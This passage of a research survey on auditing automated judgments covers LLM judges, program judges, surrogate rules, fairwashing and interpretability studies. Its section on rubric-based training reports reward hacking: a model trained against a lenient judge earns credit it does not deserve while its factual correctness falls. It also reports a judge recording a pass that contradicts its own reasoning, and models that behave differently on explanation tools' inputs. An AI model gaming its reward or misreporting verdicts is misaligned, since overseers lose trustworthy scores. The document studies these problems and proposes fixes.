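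|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Sub-criteria never reduced the error, and on HarmBench they at least roughly doubled it. The way they were built may partly explain this. A language model proposed them, and a program set their weights using 85 artificial examples, which may not resemble real responses. Whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request is also close to a single question, so adding up partial verdicts may have pulled clear cases towards the middle of the scale.

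Checking items one at a time worked better in biology, where experts had listed what each answer should contain. It helped the three smaller models, especially Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues think small models struggle to keep many criteria in mind at once. All five models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so the results may not hold for current judges.

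Splitting a judgment into parts can work well if people's scores determine how the parts are combined. In Hong and colleagues' proposed method, a language model turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, and a program checks that the evidence fits the text. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks into a final score.

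On the student essays, the four models' agreement with graders rose from 0.20–0.48 to 0.68–0.72, so the choice of executor mattered much less than before. Some of this gain came directly from human scores. When the researchers applied the same kind of regression to GPT-4o mini's ordinary scores, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.54, about a third of the gain from the full method, which reached 0.71.

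On a set of summaries, the method removed less of the executor's influence, and agreement still ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 across the four models. Its combination rule is also harder for an auditor to read, because the regression uses squares and products of the scores and then adjusts the result to match the distribution of human scores.

### Clearer rubrics and shared habits

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous, and a clearer version should help. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), with five language models as judges. They split each rubric into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. Where possible, Claude added examples that all the judges had passed or failed. The procedure used no human scores. As a control, the researchers edited an equal number of other clauses in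 the same way.

On a dataset of news summaries, the judges agreed more with each other after the edits. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters that is 1 when they always agree and 0 at chance level, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Editing the other clauses gave an alpha of 0.572. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the difference in Kendall's tau was −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement, but the test on medical conversations was weak because the edited criteria covered only 15 percent of the cases.

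Han and Kim point out that disagreement between judges can show where a clause is ambiguous but not which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose a rubric penalizes repetition in a summary, and it's unclear whether repeating a person's name counts. If an editor rules that it does, the judges will agree with one another, but they will be consistently wrong if the human raters had ignored repeated names.

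A judge can apply a precise criterion correctly and still record the wrong verdict. One criterion for medical conversations is met only if the response asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a response did ask such questions and should fail, then marked the criterion as met. The explanation was right, but an auditor who looked only at the recorded verdicts would have seen a pass.

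Human raters may also follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on nine sets of human-scored texts. The judges included three inexpensive language models from different companies and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On all seven sets with graded scales, these four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

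The difference was especially clear for essays by people learning English. The judges agreed more with one another (average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.38) than with the human labels (0.18). Human raters put 36.3 percent of scores in the top two of five levels, while no judge in this group put more than 4.2 percent there. The human raters may have known to make allowances for learners or to overlook small mistakes, which the judges' rubric did not mention. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which language models penalized minor errors that human graders discounted.

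The researchers treat this explanation as exploratory, because they formed it after looking at the errors and did not test it by adding the conventions to the rubric. Rounding also exaggerates the gap. Nearly half the human averages fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. Another model, Perplexity's Decider, was given the same criteria and exactly matched the essay labels 51.0 percent of the time, about as often as individual raters matched one another. The researchers can't explain its success, but it may have learned some human conventions from its training data, which included human ratings from one of the other sets.

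Shared habits also weaken the test of changing the executor. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors on graded criteria about which Jev was most confident and checked how the three language models had judged the same cases. The models gave Jev's wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected from independent errors. An auditor who saw all four judges agree might conclude that the rubric determined the answer, when the judges had made the same mistake.

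### Replacing the judge with programs

A program has no opinions beyond its code, so using one as the executor puts the whole rule where an auditor can read it. This is the idea behind PAJAMA, short for Program-As-a-Judge Automated Model Assessment, which first appeared in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, describe the current version, which compares two answers to a question as follows:

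1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short programs. Each follows one of ten rubrics, such as relevance, completeness or clarity, and gives any single answer a score.
2. For each pair, a program votes for the answer with the higher score but abstains if the difference is below a threshold.
3. The researchers use up to 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds and to choose the most accurate programs.
4. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from how the programs agree and disagree, then combines their votes into a probability that one answer is better.

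The table shows the percentage of unseen labels that the programs matched, without help from a language model. When every program abstained, which happened for about 3 percent of pairs, the researchers chose an answer at random.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Number of programs | Programs | GPT-5 with reasoning | Best language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 21 | 81.1 | 95.1 | 98.0 |
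| PandaLM | People | 14 | 70.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| MultiPref | People | 16 | 72.2 | 68.4 | 76.7 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 8 | 88.8 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 15 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| All pairs | | | 78.1 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

Across all pairs, the programs kept 74 percent of the best language model's improvement over guessing. They ran about 47 times as fast as a mid-sized language model of similar accuracy. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because only they learned from labelled pairs from each dataset. The researchers also removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so these figures would probably be lower on ordinary data.

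All of these figures measure accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe the programs as distilling a language model's logic, but Claude is not among the judges compared, so the results don't show how often the programs would give Claude's verdict.

Some judgment is also lost when the executor of the rubrics is ordinary code. A program can measure relevance by how many words an answer shares with the question. It can look for names, dates, numbers and citations as signs of factual reliability, but it can't check whether a statement is true. When the researchers added fake or irrelevant citations to one of two equally good answers, the programs changed their verdict in 20.3 percent of cases.

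Because the faults are in the code, people can try to fix them. The researchers had a coding agent revise the programs to ignore superficial features, for example by removing bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists. The edits reduced the share of verdicts that changed when an answer was reformatted from 23.1 to 13.7 percent. However, the reformatted answer won more often, in 53.3 percent of cases, up from 48.9 percent, so the edits made the verdicts more stable without removing the advantage of formatting. Fake citations still changed 17.3 percent of verdicts.

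PAJAMA can send its doubtful cases to a language model. It treats a case as doubtful when all the programs abstain, when their votes conflict, or when the combined probability is close to 0.5. With most of the small language models, accuracy was highest when the model decided between 32 and 42 percent of pairs and the programs decided the rest.

OLMo-2-7B, for example, was right on 75.0 percent of pairs alone and on about 80 percent when combined with the programs. The programs alone were right on 78.1 percent, so most of the gain came from their being better judges than this model. With a stronger model, OLMo-3-7B, the combination was right on 82.2 percent of pairs, only 0.6 points more than the model alone. Rao and Callison-Burch found similarly small gains when Jev passed its uncertain cases to a language model. When that model was an inexpensive one, the combination beat the best single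 judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test cases, because Jev and the model were usually wrong about the same cases.

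## Which cases a high average agreement can hide

When several judges are wrong about the same cases, an average over all cases doesn't show which ones. Fidelity has the same weakness. Suppose a scorecard matches a lender's model on 95 percent of 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom belong to a small group. The card could match the model on only 250 of those 500, no better than a coin toss, if it matches on 9,250 of the other 9,500, or 97.4 percent. Half of the disagreements would then fall on a twentieth of the applicants. In general,

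lowest possible fidelity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall fidelity) / (group's share of cases)

or zero if the result is negative. With 95 percent fidelity overall, a group that makes up a fifth of the cases is sure of at least 75 percent, but a group that makes up a twentieth is sure of nothing.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that most tests of explanations average their comparisons, and that this choice needs a justification. An auditor could instead report the fidelity for the worst group, given enough cases from that group. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include only about 50 from the small group, so a measured fidelity of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Fidelity can also be low for a certain type of case rather than a group of people. For example, J-Miner's rules did much worse on the texts that the classifier got wrong.

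### Measured gaps between groups

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of imitating a model, using a neural network and a logistic regression trained on each of four datasets. The four methods are a sum of curves (one per input), a small decision tree, SHAP, and LIME, which fits a separate linear formula around each case. The table shows, for the neural networks, how many percentage points lower fidelity was for the worst-served group than overall. It omits SHAP. When SHAP used every input, its contributions added up to the model's exact prediction, so there were no gaps.

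| Prediction | Groups | Sum of curves | Decision tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are small, but those for law students are large enough to make the overall figure misleading for some of them.

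The worst-served group can be one an auditor would not expect. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the lower figure was only 6.9 points below the average. The worse-served group must therefore make up about two-thirds of the data, and in this census sample that group is men. A likely reason is that the network seldom predicted a high income for women, so an imitation that nearly always predicted a low income would match its predictions for them.

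Shortening the explanation can widen the gaps between groups. On the intensive-care data, LIME and SHAP had larger gaps when they used fewer inputs, and the decision tree sometimes did too. The size of a gap also depends on the measure. When a tree imitated a logistic regression on the same data, the share of matching verdicts differed by 1.2 points between the sexes, but the AUC differed by 8.1 points. Few of these patients die, so most verdicts match even when the tree ranks one sex's risks poorly.

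Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by giving the tree equal numbers of cases from each group, but this didn't reliably help. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets. Training a fairer network also helped, but when the law-school network came close to equal pass rates, it predicted a pass for over 99 percent of students, which almost any rule can match.

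Later work suggests that such gaps are common. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a study that often found that the fidelity of neural network explanations differed between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) adds that explanations can be more complex for one group, and so harder to check. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a language model simulated people's survey answers. Its concordance with the real answers, a measure that is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The test included few conservatives, so the paper treats the gap as suggestive.

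### Why a simple rule can be both less accurate and less fair than it need be

Simplifying can disadvantage a group even when nobody has fitted the rules carelessly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove this for a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits them from the top. They assume that:

- each applicant has a true value, such as a chance of graduating, which depends on the applicant's features and not on group membership
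- the more valuable a combination of features is, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it
- the simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value
- no two averages are equal by coincidence

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college.

| Grades | Essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
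|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90% | 200 | 50 |
| Strong | Weak | 60% | 100 | 50 |
| Weak | Strong | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Weak | Weak | 20% | 150 | 350 |

The college ignores the essay to keep its rule simple, and fills 200 places at random from the 400 applicants with strong grades. On average it admits 50 disadvantaged students, and about 158 of the 200 graduate. It could instead first admit the 50 disadvantaged applicants who have both strong grades and strong essays, then draw the other 150 students at random from the remaining 350. It would then admit about 71 disadvantaged students, and about 161 of the 200 would graduate.

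By the theorem, every such simple rule has an alternative of this kind. For any number of places, the alternative does at least as well on both the average value of those admitted and the share who are disadvantaged, and for some number of places it does better on both. The proof creates a new cell for disadvantaged applicants whose value is above their current cell's average, or for advantaged applicants whose value is below it. Most of the proof consists of showing that this is always possible.

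A second result is that a college that ignores essays has an incentive to favour advantaged applicants, because doing so can raise its graduation rate. Among applicants with strong grades, 80 percent of the advantaged would graduate, compared with 75 percent of the disadvantaged, because fewer disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. If the college has read the essays, also knowing an applicant's group does not help it predict who will graduate.

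This doesn't show that a particular short rule is less fair than the model it replaced. If the college ranked applicants by both grades and essays, without considering their group, it would fill its 200 places from the 250 who are strong in both and admit only 40 disadvantaged students on average. Ignoring the essay raised that number to 50, but about 22 fewer students graduated. The better alternative in this example uses group membership, which the law may forbid, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is. Real groups may not satisfy the second assumption.

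### Choosing the rules that look fairest

A company can also choose its rules to hide a bias. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine that people sue a company over its model's decisions and the company answers with a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case. Their program, LaundryML, searches for the list that minimizes

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

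Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable verdicts. The company sets β and λ. Suppose β is 0.5 and two lists have the same number of rules. One list disagrees with the model on 5 percent of cases and has an unfairness of 0.13, so its first two terms add up to 0.090. The other disagrees on 9 percent and has an unfairness of 0.06, so its first two terms add up to 0.075. The program chooses the second list because its total is lower.

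LaundryML then bans individual conditions and searches again, which gives the company many lists to choose from. The researchers collected 50 lists for each of 12 settings. They picked the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model.

| Prediction | Fidelity of chosen list | Unfairness of model | Unfairness of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
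| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

A court might well reject the second list, which contradicts the model on a quarter of cases. The first is more convincing. A tool that ranks inputs by influence put gender second for the income model and last for the list. Explaining single decisions was easier still. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable verdict, the program could find a list that gave the same verdict and showed no gap among similar people.

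A rule can look fairer than the model it copies and lose very little fidelity. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a model approves 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. A rule that copies every verdict, except that it approves ten more of every 100 women, halves the gap to 10 points and still agrees with the model on 95 percent of applicants. If women were only a tenth of applicants, it would agree on 99 percent. A short list of rules can't copy the other verdicts perfectly, but when many lists fit almost equally well, some are likely to have a smaller gap.

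In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the exercise with four kinds of black box and four datasets. Logistic regressions with at most half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 81 percent on reoffending, 90 percent on credit-card default, 92 percent on income and 96 percent on bank marketing. The credit-card result means little, because the model's original approval gap was only about 3 points. Fidelity was about as high on people outside the data used to fit the rules, and on other models trained for the same task. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity to detect the trick.

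The researchers suggest finding the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If those surrogates have gaps of anywhere from 2 to 20 points, a single one with a gap of 4 is poor evidence that the model is fair. Another approach compares fidelity between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

rule's gap − model's gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

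where an error is +1 if only the rule approves the applicant, −1 if only the model does, and 0 if they agree. A rule that hides ten points of a gap must therefore have average errors that differ by ten points. Large differences in fidelity are only a warning sign, since any imperfect surrogate will have some. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that no method can eliminate fairwashing in general.

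Even an accurate surrogate can make discrimination hard to notice. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) had expected a decision tree to place a discriminating question near the top, but *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* shows how someone can push that question to a deeper level. This is easier when the discrimination affects only part of a group.

An auditor who can run the model can measure its gap directly, without the surrogate, but only if the owner answers honestly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) study owners who may try to mislead the audit. A model can also behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so that a harmless feature appears to drive its decisions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon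 Set* (2026) tests a measure called AXE against this trick. In its tests, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones.

### Inputs unlike those used to fit the rules

Fidelity also depends on where the test cases come from. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on Californian house prices and fitted a linear surrogate to it, using only homes in the middle 80 percent of the income range. On similar homes, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of about 0.65. In the lowest-income tenth, this fell to 0.29, although the network's price errors hardly grew. In the highest-income tenth, it was again about 0.65, but the network's errors nearly doubled and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did.

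Some of the drop may be an artefact of R², which falls when the network's predictions vary less, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. Lenders can look for such drops early by running the model on unusual applicants. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) does this for bail, academic and health data, reporting fidelity separately for the original and shifted cases.

### When people or models aim at the criteria

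Publishing a rule can change the cases it is applied to, because people adjust what it measures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya with a smartphone app that imitated digital lenders. Making an ordinary decision rule public led to an estimated loss of 23 percent, compared with about 8 percent for a rule designed to anticipate manipulation. A rule is easier to game when people can easily change what it measures. A defendant can't change their age or erase a missed court date, so the two-line bail card would be hard to game.

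The pressure is stronger when developers train a chatbot on a rubric, because training reinforces anything that raises the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. Three leading models not used in the training then checked the answers.

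When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, it increasingly gave the model credit it didn't deserve. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

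Training with a stronger judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws. The three checkers compared medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained using the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

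Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' one-sidedness explains this. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It's easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria the model met for including something rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share it met for being correct or leaving something out fell slightly. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and people didn't make the overall comparisons. The checkers may also dislike long answers more than a patient would.

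Other researchers have proposed fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model doesn't always train on the same criteria. This may make the rubric harder to game, but it can't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

### Flagging cases that no rule covers

An ordinary scorecard or decision tree produces a verdict on every case, however unusual. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) presents the program CoBoT, whose rules deliberately leave some cases without a verdict. CoBoT records each case it receives with the model's verdict, and its rules must match every recorded verdict. Each rule covers a range of values for up to three inputs. One rule might reject applicants with debts of 40 to 60 percent of income and one to three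 missed payments. No range extends beyond the values in the recorded cases.

The program handles each new case as follows:

1. It runs the model to get a verdict, then uses LIME to find up to three inputs that most supported that verdict.
2. It looks up the boxes for that combination of inputs. If there are none, it creates a box that contains only the new case.
3. If the case lies outside all the existing boxes, the program tries to stretch one with the same verdict to include it. If that would conflict with other cases, it creates a new box.
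4. If the case lies inside a box with a different verdict, the program dissolves the box and regroups its cases.

Suppose the model rejects someone with debts of 65 percent and two missed payments, for the same two reasons. The program flags the case as uncovered and extends the box to 65 percent if it can. When two cases have identical values on the chosen inputs but different verdicts, no box can separate them, so the program allows one more input per rule and rebuilds all the boxes from its records.

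Müller and colleagues tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. Of 4,177 cases, 187 (4.5 percent) triggered an update. The final rules had 20 boxes, each with at most three inputs.

These rules match the model on every recorded case by design, so their perfect score is no evidence of how they will do on the next case. The 95.5 percent of cases that needed no update are better evidence, but that figure also overstates how good the boxes are. The 20 boxes cover 16 combinations of inputs, so at least 12 combinations have only one box and so only one possible verdict. For those, LIME's choice of inputs already determines the verdict, and LIME makes that choice after seeing the model's verdict, so a clerk without access to the model couldn't apply the rules at all.

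CoBoT is therefore more useful for monitoring a model than for replacing it. Because its rules reproduce every recorded verdict, they also reproduce any gap between groups in those records. A company could make the rules look fairer than the model only by tampering with the records or leaving cases out. An auditor could count the updates by group to see whether a small group accounts for most of them, but the abalone test didn't include this count. The records describe one fixed version of the model, so a lender that retrains its model has to collect new verdicts and rebuild the boxes.

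## Whether people can use the rules to catch errors

CoBoT can flag a case that its rules don't cover, but not one that the model gets wrong, because its rules repeat the model's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, a person has to apply the rules to a case, predict the model's verdict and notice when that verdict is wrong. Someone may be good at only some of these tasks, and may like a format without being good at any of them. The 36 readers in the loan study rated how easy each format was and answered questions about single conditions, but they never worked out a full verdict or looked for a mistake.

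### Predicting a model and correcting it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. One version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some people saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The versions gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from the presentation.

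In the first experiment, people guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers measured two distances:

simulation error = |formula's price − person's guess of the formula's price|

deviation = |formula's price − person's own final estimate|

A low simulation error means someone can predict the price the formula will give. Deviation, the gap between a person's own price estimate and the formula's, should be low for ordinary apartments, because the formula priced those better than people did, and high when the formula is badly wrong.

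People who saw the two-input formula with its weights were the best at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. When an apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the formula's output and at estimating prices.

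Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. People who had just worked out the formula's high price may also have kept their own estimates close to it. In the third experiment, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the formula, and visible weights no longer did harm. The fourth experiment dropped the initial estimates, and the harm returned. It largely disappeared when a warning pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms.

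The participants were members of the public, and the errors involved only a few odd apartments. An experienced valuer might have noticed the bathrooms without a warning. The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartment after seeing how much the formula added to the price for each bathroom. Readable rules may therefore be more useful to an auditor searching for bad cases than to a clerk working through a queue.

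Later results are mixed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw a readable model made smaller errors on average when predicting bike demand. The paper describes this as a trend, and average error doesn't show whether people caught the model's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones.

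### Reading rules and remembering them

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes an experiment in which 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. They learned about the network from a small decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of both, and made their predictions sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The explanations matched the network on 90 percent of the cases chosen for the experiment, so someone who applied one perfectly would have scored 90 percent.

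People who could see the tree correctly predicted 78.7 percent of verdicts on mushrooms and 74.8 percent on wine. From memory, they predicted only 63.9 percent on each, where guessing would give 50. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. They scored 72.3 percent on wine from memory, but only 65.6 percent on mushrooms even with the weights in view.

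People found it much harder to flip the network's verdict by changing one attribute. On wine, they succeeded 26.8 percent of the time with the tree and 43.6 percent with the weights. Those who had the tree made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past its thresholds, and the network's own boundaries were often somewhere else. Similarly, if a surrogate's threshold for debt is 40 percent of income, a rejected borrower who gets down to 39 percent may not change the model's decision.

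Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions at the start and did not take part, so the general public would probably do worse than the participants did.

Inaccurate explanations make prediction even harder. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used highlighted graphs instead of rules. A simulated classifier sorted curves by whether one stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the highlighting was meant to mark that stretch. The researchers shifted the highlighting by different amounts for four groups of about 50 people.

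| Overlap between the highlighting and the right stretch | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the highlighting was almost useless once the overlap fell to 70 percent. The drop from 100 to 85 percent could be due to chance. These percentages measure position, not agreement on verdicts, so they don't set a minimum fidelity for rules.

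Even with perfect highlighting, many people's accuracy stayed near 50 percent, while others did very well. Some people who made accurate predictions still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using. People's ratings of the explanation tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. An auditor who relies on such ratings could therefore be misled when the explanation is poor.

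### Turning an LLM judge's verdicts into rules

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tried to give people a readable account of an LLM judge. Their program, GloVE, first explains single verdicts and then merges the explanations. In one example, a judge had labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The program works as follows:

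1. For each prompt, a separate language model suggests reasons for both verdicts, such as "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge, and a language model discards any reason that those words don't support.
3. The program combines the remaining reasons into a short explanation: harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context.
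4. It groups similar reasons from many prompts, and a language model proposes names for each group.
5. A fact-checking program picks the name that the most reasons in the group imply, and GloVE merges those reasons under it.
6. After several rounds of merging, GloVE writes out rules such as "harmful if violent, despite a cooking context".

A rule with a "despite" part applies only if the prompt contains the main reason and at least one of the opposing reasons. A reader could easily take the "despite" part as optional and apply the rule to a violent prompt that has nothing to do with cooking.

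Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges that screen prompts for harm, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. Over seven datasets, GloVE's rules matched an average of 85 percent of Granite Guardian's verdicts and 78 percent of Llama Guard's. GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from individual words, matched 52 and 80 percent, so GloVE was clearly better only for Granite Guardian. GloVE's highest scores, 95 to 98 percent, were on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but both are collections of harmful requests, so a rule that always answered "harmful" would probably do about as well on them.

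In the user study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues at IBM saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted a judge's verdict on ten prompts. They were right 60 percent of the time with GloVE and 58 percent with GELPE, a difference of about two answers out of 90 if the groups were equal. Nobody made predictions without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. The prompts came from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. On that dataset, GloVE's rules matched only 74 percent of Granite Guardian's verdicts and 60 percent of Llama Guard's, which limited how accurate even someone who applied them perfectly could be. Participants did rate GloVE's rules as more useful than GELPE's.

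### Rules that clash and conditions that do nothing

Two defects can make even a short set of rules hard to use. Suppose a lender has these three:

1. Approve an applicant who owns a home and has no missed payments.
2. Approve an applicant who rents and has no missed payments.
3. Reject an applicant whose debts are above 60 percent of income and above 40 percent of income.

A homeowner with no missed payments and debts of 70 percent meets both rule 1 and rule 3, which lead to opposite decisions. Two clerks could therefore follow the rules correctly and disagree. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls this kind of conflict between rules negative overlap. The lender needs to specify which rule takes priority.

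Two of the conditions are also redundant. In rule 3, "above 40 percent" is unnecessary because debts above 60 percent are always above 40. The redundant condition in rule 1, "owns a home", is harder to see. If every applicant either owns or rents, the lender can delete it without changing any decision, because the shortened rule would add only renters with no missed payments, and rule 2 already approves them. A clerk who copied the original rule 1 into a letter would wrongly suggest that owning a home had mattered.

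Siala and colleagues prove when someone can treat the inputs in a rule as the reasons for its verdict. If the rule that applies doesn't overlap with any rule that gives a different verdict, its inputs are enough to determine the verdict. If the rule set also has no redundant conditions, all of those inputs are needed. Otherwise, finding a minimal set of reasons can take too much computation to do by hand.

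A program can find both defects. To detect a clash, it uses a logic solver to check whether any possible applicant could meet both rules. The researchers ran such checks on rules from widely used software. In rule sets made with the Orange toolkit, about half of all pairs of rules with different verdicts could clash. With Boomer, another rule-learning program, the figure was 99 percent, but Boomer adds up the votes of many rules, so overlap is part of its design. Some of these clashes may involve combinations of values that hardly ever occur.

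Decision trees avoid clashes between rules because each case follows only one path. But all 175 ordinary classification trees that the researchers finished checking had conditions that other paths made redundant. On average, a third of the conditions were redundant. Among trees from a program that searches for the best possible tree, those with any redundant conditions averaged 10 percent.

Explanations of single decisions can also clash. The Anchors method gives each decision a short rule meant to be sufficient for it. Siala and colleagues collected these rules for 12 combinations of dataset and model and found clashes in every one. For a logistic regression on loan data, 9.4 percent of the pairs of rules with different verdicts could clash, so two borrowers could receive reasons that contradict each other when applied to a third.

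### When there are too many rules

The number of pairs of rules grows quickly as rules are added, so a reader of a long set has little chance of finding the rules that conflict. In *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) built a set of 384 rules to imitate a random forest on applications for home-equity credit. The set had 3,019 conditions in total, and 89 percent of the rules had more than five conditions each.

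They then summarized the rules themselves. Their program repeatedly takes the two most similar rules with the same verdict and replaces them with one broad enough to cover both. For example, it could merge a rule for debts of 20 to 30 percent with one for debts of 30 to 50 percent. The new rule may also cover some original rules with the opposite verdict, so the program checks its coherence:

coherence = (covered rules with the same verdict) / (all covered rules)

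A user sets the lowest coherence to accept. In the table, fidelity means agreement with the original 384 rules, not with the random forest.

| Lowest coherence allowed | Rules | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 384 | 3,019 | 100% |
| 1.00 | 351 | 2,603 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 323 | 2,291 | 97% |
| 0.75 | 257 | 1,693 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 158 | 941 | 73% |

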